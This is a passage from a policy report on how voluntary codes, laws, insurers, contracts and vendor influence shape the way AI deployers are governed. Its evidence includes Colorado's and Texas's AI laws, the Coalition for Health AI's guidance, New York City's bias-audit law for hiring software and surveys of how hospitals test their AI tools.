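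The law doesn't require audits. It lets auditors take payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, though an auditor may still hope for repeat business. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the law and a companion bill that sets up a register of auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the alliance argued that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

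An association can also become liable for its own code. In 1990 the Alabama Supreme Court held that the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, owed a duty of care to people who used pools built to its standards. The risk of liability may encourage associations to write standards carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to publish anything precise.

### Legal defences for following a framework

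A legislature can directly reward companies that follow a recognised framework by giving them a defence in court. Most American laws that do this for AI refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| State law | Status | What a deployer gains by following a framework |
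|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Repealed in May 2026 without ever taking effect | Would have helped it show reasonable care |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | No specific defence |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | A defence against state enforcement |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; audit criteria due by 1 January 2028 | An audit counts as evidence |

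Colorado's original AI act would have given deployers the clearest reason to adopt a framework. It required them to use reasonable care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. Businesses objected that the act was too complex, and xAI sued to block it. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026.

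The new law removed the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Deployers must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, such as on a job, loan or insurance. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for a human review.

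An association code could still help with these duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a code could spell out what that means for recruiters. A recruiter that provided less review than its own association considered reasonable might struggle to justify it. But the law doesn't guarantee any credit for following such a code, and it largely exempts two of the sectors most likely to have one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that insurers who comply with the state's insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant with this law, and that most health-care providers face only limited duties.

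Penalties under Colorado's AI law can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking enforcement action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This graduated sanction has the same weakness as a small first fine, because a company that expects a warning before any penalty can save money by not complying until the warning comes.

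Early enforcement may be light. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, which wanted a binding delay of at least 12 months because such a statement doesn't limit what the department does later. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that, as of 20 November, the law was still due to apply on 1 January.

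Texas now offers the stronger incentive. According to DLA Piper (2025), a defendant may escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". An association could argue that its code qualifies, though a two-page list of principles would be a weak candidate. Lawyers disagree about how much protection the law gives. DLA Piper describes a bar on liability, while National Law Review describes a presumption of reasonable care, which the state could rebut.

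The defence is worth only as much as the liability it removes. National Law Review puts the penalty for a violation that a company can't correct at $80,000 to $200,000. If the chance of enforcement were one in four, the defence would save a company at most $50,000 on average per violation, so a single violation would not justify an expensive compliance programme. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026) also reports that the Texas law prohibits only intentional discrimination. A recruiter whose tool rejects disabled applicants by accident has not broken this law and doesn't need the defence, though it could still be liable under other discrimination laws.

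### Insurers and large customers

An insurer needs no new law to refuse to cover a company, charge it more or decline to pay a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber insurance policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation, which left it without that cover after the attack.

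The same could happen to a deployer that told its insurer it followed an AI code. Insurers have reason to start asking deployers about such codes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. A deployer that wants cover for such harm may have to show how it checks its systems, and an association code would give the insurer a list of questions to ask. However, insurers have little reason to ask about harm that never leads to a claim.

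Customers can make a code binding by writing it into their contracts. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections against cyberattacks. For companies that depend on government work, the certificate is in practice no longer voluntary. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims, although some of the difference is probably due to which organisations choose to adopt them.

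A hospital group or a large employer could do the same with an AI code. If an agency's contract required it to test its screening tool every six months and share the results, the employer could end the contract when the tests stopped. The employer would be likely to notice, and the agency would lose a client, which for many agencies is worth far more than association membership. This works only if the code contains a requirement precise enough to put in a contract.

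## Who writes the guidance, and how much do AI vendors shape it?

The people who write AI codes for deployers often include employees of the companies that sell the systems. Vendors join deployers' associations, sponsor them, lead their working groups and supply the forms that members fill in. Vendors have reasons to prefer some rules to others, but they also know things about their products that no deployer could find out alone. Researchers have documented vendors' participation much better than their influence. In American health care, for example, a coalition with vendors among its founders helped write guidance that gives all its main duties to hospitals, but the guidance might have looked the same without the vendors.

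### How vendors get a say

Trade associations often let suppliers join as associate members. These members usually can't vote on the association's policy, but they attend its meetings, speak at its conferences and get to know the staff who write guidance.

An association's sponsors can matter more than its members. The App Association represents small software developers, but it confirmed to Bloomberg in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. The association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) divides AI duties among developers, deployers and others, assigning each duty to whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce the risk. The principle is reasonable and nothing suggests that Apple wrote it, but readers who saw only the association's name would not know about Apple's funding.

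Vendors can also draft the guidance. Most recruiters' and insurers' associations employ few AI specialists, so they rely on volunteers, and a large software company can spare an expert for a year of meetings more easily than a small recruitment agency can.

Finally, vendors and advisers supply templates and training. AI & Partners, a private firm, wrote the *EU AI Act Code of Conduct* (2024), a ready-made code for deployers. Under the code, deployers "must disclose the decision-making processes employed by AI systems", including the algorithms and data inputs. The AI Act contains no such general duty for deployers, and a recruiter using someone else's tool could not meet it without the vendor's help. The firm describes its code as guidelines, but a recruiter who took "must" literally might well conclude that it needed to hire an adviser.

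### What a vendor could gain

AI vendors gain most directly from a rule that puts a duty on the deployer instead of on them. BSA (2025), the software association that later opposed California's audit law, argues against strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. It reasons that outcomes "depend heavily on how an AI tool is deployed". This is true, but it also suits companies that sell AI tools. BSA does accept some duties for them. In a 2023 paper, it proposed that developers of high-risk systems document each system's purpose, known limitations and likely risks.

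The cost of testing an AI tool could depend heavily on who has to do it. In an invented example, a vendor sells the same screening tool to 1,000 recruiters. The vendor could test it for bias once, for £200,000, or a code could require every recruiter to test it at a cost of £10,000 each, which is £10 million in total.

| | Vendor tests once | Every recruiter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the vendor | £200,000 | None |
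| Cost to all recruiters | None directly | £10 million |
| Total | £200,000 | £10 million |

If the duty to test the tool falls on recruiters, the vendor saves £200,000, but the total cost is 50 times higher. The vendor could instead test the tool itself and charge each recruiter an extra £200. However, its test would find only flaws that affect all its customers, so a good code would probably require both the vendor and the recruiters to test.

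A vendor can also gain from a definition that its product already meets. If a code requires human review and defines it as a person confirming the tool's ranking of applicants, any tool with a "confirm" button complies. The employer using it complies too, even if its staff click the button without reading any applications.

The third possible gain is a rule that creates demand for more software. A code that calls for hospitals to monitor every AI tool continuously makes monitoring software easier to sell. The software may be worth buying, but its vendor is not the best judge of how much monitoring hospitals need.

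These interests don't always lead to lopsided rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes separate guidelines for companies that use AI and companies that build models. Its *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* and *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* both call for an independent audit at least once a year. However, an audit costs a small customer a much larger share of its income than a large vendor.

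### How advisers come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe's privacy seals) explained how organisations and their advisers can end up deciding what a law means. Her book *Working Law* (2016) is mainly about American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but contained little detail about what employers had to do to comply. Employers turned to personnel managers and lawyers, who recommended written policies, complaints procedures and training. These advisers had an interest in describing the legal risk as serious and their own services as the solution.

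As more employers adopted these measures, people came to expect them of any responsible employer. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, sometimes without asking whether the measures worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care, for example by offering a complaints procedure that the employee had unreasonably failed to use.

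Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to control. She and her colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures, and were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power.

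Vendors have a larger role in a later version of the theory. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argued that companies selling privacy software build their own reading of the law into their products. Customers adopt that reading when they buy the software, perhaps without their legal departments considering it.

Something similar could happen with AI. Colorado's new law will require human review of certain decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable", and no court has yet decided what that means. A vendor might offer a review feature that takes a few seconds per applicant. If a recruiters' association recommended the feature and most recruiters bought it, a judge might accept a few seconds of review as normal practice.

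That is only a prediction, and Edelman's theory doesn't imply that the measures are useless. A complaints procedure can help employees even if a lawyer recommended it for selfish reasons, and a measure may spread because it works. But once courts accept a measure, nobody has much reason to check whether it works.

### Who takes part in drafting

Vendors are well represented in the bodies that write technical standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, examined the committee writing European standards to support the AI Act. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. Some of the companies may be deployers, so the vendors' share may be lower than 55%. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's involvement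 in setting these standards could weaken the limits the standards place on AI agents.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about industry influence over government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials discuss), thirteen advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. These are expert opinions, so they don't measure how much influence companies have, and because they concern public policy, they may not apply to trade associations.

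*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that in AI those experts often work for large technology companies. Trade association staff are in the same position, and probably have less money to hire their own experts.

However, vendors do not seem to overwhelm officials with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that organisations and individuals sent to US agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

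Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses overall and 3.3 times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments while their associations supply the legal ones. If so, counting only the vendors that commented under their own names would miss part of their effort. The study left out more than 10,000 short comments, mostly from individuals, so it describes organised commenters better than the public.

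Some writers think the danger of capture is exaggerated. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors, and AI threatens many established interests, including the health-care industry, financial services and lawyers. Deployers' associations might therefore write biased guidance even without vendors. A lawyers' association, for example, might favour guidance that keeps work for lawyers.

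### Counting duties in a technology association's framework

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, published an 11-page AI Accountability Framework in 2024. It covers developers, deployers and "integrators" (companies that build someone else's model into a product). Burgan, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, listed the framework's seven baseline practices. The table sorts them by who could carry them out.

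| Practice | Developer, deployer or both? |
|---|---|
| Assess risks and impacts early and continuously | Both |
| Test frontier models for weaknesses before release | Developer |
| Document the system and share information with others in the supply chain | Both |
| Explain the system to users and tell them when they are dealing with AI | Both |
| Use secure, accurate and relevant training data | Developer |
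| Design systems to be secure | Developer |
| Appoint AI risk officers and train staff | Both |

By this count, three practices fall to developers alone, four to both developers and deployers, and none to deployers alone. The vendors' association was therefore presumably not trying to push all the work onto its customers. The count is rough, since a single practice may contain several duties, and a deployer that trains its own model would have to follow all seven.

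ITI's members may have to do little to follow the framework, though. It describes practices that companies already use, so a member could endorse it without changing anything. It also defines auditability modestly, as keeping records of an organisation's risk assessments, so a company could meet the definition without ever letting an auditor in.

ITI hoped policymakers would build on the framework. ANSI's *ITI and NIST Virtual Event* (2024) advertised a joint event on AI accountability with ITI's president and the policy director of the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. The event shows that ITI had access to officials, but not that they changed their minds.

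Counting duties can also be misleading if each party blames another when something goes wrong. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the model's developer blaming the customer's configuration, the cloud company blaming the customer, and the team that built the application blaming the model's limitations. CoSAI's founders include Google and Microsoft. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) tries to settle such disputes in advance by assigning responsibilities to each role. A deployer would benefit from knowing its responsibilities before it signs a contract, but it might want its own association to check how they are divided first.

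### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is the clearest example of vendors and deployers writing guidance together. It relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, and by late 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, technology companies and, by CHAI's own count, 700 startups. Its members sell to one another, so it is not a trade association in the usual sense.

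Health systems and startups both fund CHAI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, founding health systems including Duke and the Mayo Clinic pledged $1.25 million. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, but CHAI has not disclosed the terms. If CHAI earns more when those startups sell more, it has a financial interest in the products its guidance covers.

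Vendors also had formal roles in CHAI. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reported in October 2025 that CHAI had about 15 working groups on particular uses of AI, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft. Founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the board of directors.

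CHAI planned a national network of about 30 laboratories that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them, which might have been uncomfortable for vendors. It abandoned the plan in early 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring the tools once they were in use. One well-resourced hospital system was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

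CHAI then chose several vendors of monitoring and governance software as partners and recommended them to its members. The vendors agreed to follow its standards and built its forms into their products. One of them, Signal1, can produce reports in the format of CHAI's "model card", a short description of an AI tool that resembles a nutrition label.

This sequence fits both the suspicion that vendors prefer checks that sell more software and Anderson's explanation equally well. Signal1's chief operating officer described hospitals going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300, and a hospital with 300 tools needs some way to keep track of them. But the change moved the main check from before the sale, when it could stop a purchase, to after the sale, when the hospital has to pay for the check and run it.

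### Guidance for hospitals

In June 2025 CHAI formed a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Joint Commission (2025) announced that the partners would promote their guidance in more than 80% of the country's health-care organisations and programmes. The guidance appeared in September. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) explains that it has seven elements, which healthcare providers are meant to put into practice:

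- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuous quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of AI safety problems
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

All seven are duties for the hospital. This is weak evidence of vendor influence, because the Joint Commission accredits hospitals and has no authority over software companies. It would probably have written duties for hospitals whoever its partner was. A fairer test would be how much the guidance calls on hospitals to demand from vendors, because CHAI's members have conflicting interests on that question.

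The Joint Commission went further in June 2026, when it launched a certification for organisations that can demonstrate good data management, monitoring, bias reduction and training (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn it, in August. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that the health system had been refining its AI governance for years. Its certificate may therefore signal good governance, but the certification can't have caused the governance that was already in place.

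Voluntary guidance from an accreditor could also gain legal force in the way Edelman described. In 1965, the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards when judging a hospital's care. A patient harmed by an AI tool might cite the seven elements as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does, and a hospital might cite its certificate as evidence that it had been careful.

### The criticism and CHAI's reply

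In October 2025 two senior health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the previous administration of giving CHAI and its technology backers the power to regulate startups, and asked why a government would leave regulation to companies that profit from it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Microsoft and Amazon later left CHAI.

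Anderson replied that CHAI had nothing to do with government regulation and that joining was voluntary. He told Gizmodo that each company had only one seat in a working group and that startups outnumbered the large technology companies. He said startups joined because they wanted to understand their customers.

His answer addresses voting better than drafting. A company that leads a working group can set the agenda and write the first version, even with only one seat. Founding partners also had guaranteed advisory seats, which an ordinary startup did not.

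The critics had interests too. One of them, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups that compete with large technology companies. Much of the criticism concerned whether large vendors would shut out small ones. Hospitals worry about whether vendors of any size will leave them with the work and the liability, and adding more startups to a working group would not address that.

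The departure of Microsoft and Amazon is a weak test of their influence. If they had been keeping duties off vendors, later documents might have shifted some duties from hospitals to vendors. But the 2026 certification covers much the same hospital duties as the 2025 guidance. This could be because the two companies had made little difference, because the remaining vendors wanted the same things, or because the Joint Commission certifies only hospitals.

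### What deployers can get from vendors

Guidance written without vendors would also have problems, because it would lack information that vendors hold. A hospital can measure how a tool performs on its own patients, but it can't see which data the vendor used for training or what went wrong during development. NTIA, a US government agency, concludes in *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain* that everyone involved with a system must share responsibility for providing the information needed to hold people to account. Vendors can also tell a working group which requirements are technically impossible, though the group may struggle to distinguish these from requirements that are merely expensive.

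CHAI's model card is a standard form for getting some of this information. Anderson said it was needed because "the ultimate liable party when a model is used is not the vendor" but the doctor or the health system. Vendors and hospitals negotiated the minimum it should disclose. The card describes the training data and methods in general terms but does not require vendors to reveal their intellectual property. It probably gives a small clinic more information than the clinic could have obtained alone, though a large hospital system might have been able to demand more.

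Universities have a similar arrangement through EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, which helps produce a standard security questionnaire for vendors. It has included questions about AI since 2025. A vendor can complete the questionnaire once and send it to many universities, which saves both sides time. EDUCAUSE also has corporate members that sell to universities, so taking vendors' money does not necessarily stop an association from questioning them.

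An association can go further and negotiate contract terms, because a vendor that would ignore one customer may listen to many. In an invented example, recruiters want a clause that obliges the vendor to share its test results. It would cost the vendor £100,000 a year to comply, and each recruiter brings it £2,000 a year in profit. If *k* recruiters threaten to leave unless they get the clause, the vendor should accept when

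2,000*k* > 100,000,

that is, when more than 50 recruiters make the threat. One recruiter has no chance, but an association with 200 members might succeed if more than a quarter of them were serious. As with the clothing brands, competition law may prevent members from threatening a joint boycott. An association can more safely publish model terms and let each member decide whether to insist on them.

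The most developed model contract terms for AI come from public buyers. The city of Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms, and a group supported by the European Commission later used them as the basis for model AI clauses that any public body in the EU can adopt. The clauses cover matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. But they apply only if the buyer includes them in a contract and the vendor agrees to sign it.

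Contract terms written by an industry association have become standard in finance. After a few investment funds refused to accept Argentina's debt restructuring, the International Capital Market Association published model clauses in 2014 that let a large majority of a government's creditors bind the rest. The International Monetary Fund later found that nearly nine in ten new international government bonds, by value, included such clauses. However, the Fund and the US Treasury had backed the clauses, and most borrowers and investors stood to gain from orderly restructurings. A clause that made AI vendors pay for discriminatory errors would face much more resistance.

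To find out whether model terms change AI contracts, an association could compare its members' contracts from before and after it published the terms. The comparison would be better if it included contracts that non-members signed with the same vendors, because the vendors may have been improving their terms for everyone.

### Telling influence from presence

A vendor may help draft guidance without influencing it, or influence it heavily from outside the drafting group. One way to assess a vendor's influence is to compare a draft with the final version and see whose requests the drafters accepted.

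In its comments on drafts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ITI, a well-connected industry association, asked more than once for a separate function called "Respond". The final version, published in January 2023, does not have one. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and responding to risks is part of "Manage". ITI may have had more success with other requests.

A proper test would cover every request and separate those that only vendors made from those that others made too. The figures below are invented.

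| Who asked for the change? | Requests | Accepted if vendors have extra influence | Accepted if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vendors | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |
| Only deployers or the public | 40 | 8 (20%) | 16 (40%) |
| Both | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |

In the last column, the drafters still accept 32 of the vendors' 60 requests, or 53%. Reporting only that figure could make ordinary consultation look like capture. The gap between the first two rows is more informative, but it might exist because vendors made more sensible suggestions. Researchers could ask independent experts to rate the requests without knowing who made them, and look separately at changes that moved costs from vendors to deployers.

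Copied wording is stronger evidence. In 2013, a project called LobbyPlag compared amendments to the EU's planned data protection law with lobbying papers and found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages word for word from companies such as Amazon and eBay. An amendment can still fail after it is proposed, so the copying alone doesn't prove that the companies changed the law.

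An official reply to a comment is weaker evidence that the comment had any influence. In a study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, Love found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies mention comments partly to protect themselves in court. Similarly, an association that lists hundreds of contributors to its code may be showing only that it consulted them.

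Comparing drafts can also miss a vendor's influence when the vendor's employee writes the first draft, because the vendor may then have nothing to change later. Agenda-setting, the channel that the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews mentioned most often, is therefore the hardest to detect. An association could make agenda-setting easier to detect by publishing the first draft with its writers' names and employers, every comment the association received, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

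## What do deployers do when AI rules are voluntary or weakly enforced?

No published study appears to have measured whether an association's AI code changed what its members do. The foundation that checks the Dutch insurers' framework planned to finish a second round of tests in June 2026. This may allow the first before-and-after comparison, though it would lack a comparison group.

The closest evidence comes from New York City employers and American hospitals. The city requires employers to audit certain hiring software for bias but lets them judge whether the law covers them. Few have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many were required to. Hospitals had few binding rules on testing AI tools at the time of a 2024 survey. Most said they tested at least some of their tools, but these figures are self-reported.

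### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion software since July 2023 and is enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice.

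An independent auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for each sex and ethnic group, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores badly can still comply by publishing the result.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

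For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant would. The students did this in autumn 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Their search and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

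The compliance rate looks like 5%, but nobody knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered. The rate was about 10% if the law covered half of them and 52% if it covered one in ten. The researchers call this problem "null compliance". An employer with no visible audit may be breaking the law, but it may also not use a tool the law covers, or it may have posted its audit where the students didn't find it.

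When the researchers contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. A count of published audits would miss this effect of the law.

Employers also have a reason to keep an audit private. A ratio below 80% could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 80% for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

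*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits in a search that ended in November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies used applicant-tracking software. Some of the companies without a known audit may not have needed one, because such software doesn't always rank candidates and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

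A passing score can also depend on which applicants the auditor leaves out. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women. The women's selection rate is 84% of the men's, so the tool passes the rule's 80% threshold. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool selected 50, the women's rate would fall from 42% to 36%, or 73% of the men's rate, and the tool would fail.

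### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These companies had published audits, so they were probably more careful than average.

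The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

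The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells help with these audits, expect stronger enforcement as a result. But the department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

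Enforcement may still become stricter. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff, under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. But the department enforces many other laws, so hiring software may not be a priority.

Association codes could run into the same problems as New York's Local Law 144, even though that law is binding. Its maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day deters few employers if they are very unlikely to be fined, and most associations can't fine anyone. But an association could avoid null compliance by making every member list its AI tools and explain which ones it considers outside the code. The Dutch foundation knew which 86 insurers had claimed an exemption, while New York had no such list.

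### Hospitals that test their tools

The best figures on testing come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with government funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers on predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their electronic records, and the table covers those hospitals.

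| What the hospital checked | At least some tools, 2024 | All or most tools, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 | All or most tools, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% | 44% |
| Performance once in use | 79% | 58% | 18% | Not asked |

Very few hospitals said they checked none of their AI tools. For bias, 74% said they checked at least some tools and 21% didn't know, which leaves about 5% that checked none. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person didn't know whether anyone checked for bias, a clinical team may have been doing it, or nobody may have been.

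These figures probably overstate how common good practices are among hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey, reports that 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and location, but they couldn't correct for any greater willingness to respond among hospitals with good practices to report. The percentages also don't show how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result ever stopped a hospital from using a tool.

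Even so, the hospitals' answers suggest that some deployers act without a code. The share that checked all or most of their tools for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year. The Joint Commission and CHAI did not publish their guidance until September 2025, so it can't explain the rise. If they had published it in 2023, the rise could have been mistaken for its effect.

Larger hospitals and those in a hospital group were more likely to report testing for accuracy and bias. They were also more likely to use predictive AI. This suggests that money and staff matter, and a code doesn't provide either. A small hospital might sign a code in good faith and still have nobody who can run the tests.

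The 2024 figures may already be out of date for the tools that hospitals now use most. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was turning recordings of appointments into clinical notes. The study did not measure whether hospitals tested these tools, and checking a written note is a different task from checking a risk score.

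UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes significant gaps in how health systems validate AI. Its survey covered just over two dozen leaders, so it can't show how common these gaps are.

### Having a policy and following it

The hospital survey also allows a rough comparison between governance and practice. Only 3% of hospitals using predictive AI said that none of the people or bodies listed in the survey was accountable for evaluating it. A specific committee or task force was accountable in 66%, but only 57% checked all or most of their tools for bias. Almost all of these hospitals would therefore already comply with a code that told them to make someone responsible for AI, even if they did no more testing.

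IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) suggests a wider gap among other organisations. It covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. About 37% had an AI governance policy, and 34% of those (about one in eight of all 600) regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without approval. These organisations may have been less careful than most, and IBM sells security services, but the survey is useful because it measures having a policy separately from checking whether staff follow it.

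Employees' accounts are consistent with this. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. A manager answering a survey about company policy might not know this. Both surveys are only indirect evidence about association codes, because they concern companies' own policies and neither shows what staff would have done without a policy.

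There is similar evidence about the companies that develop AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores covered only what companies had disclosed, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly. Developers are also few and closely watched, so their record is weak evidence of how a recruitment agency or a hospital would behave.

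### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment that tested this on 63 students and 105 professional developers.

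Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it rested on the ACM code, which they showed them in a short version. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas. In one, a developer could download work data to a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to download the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not.

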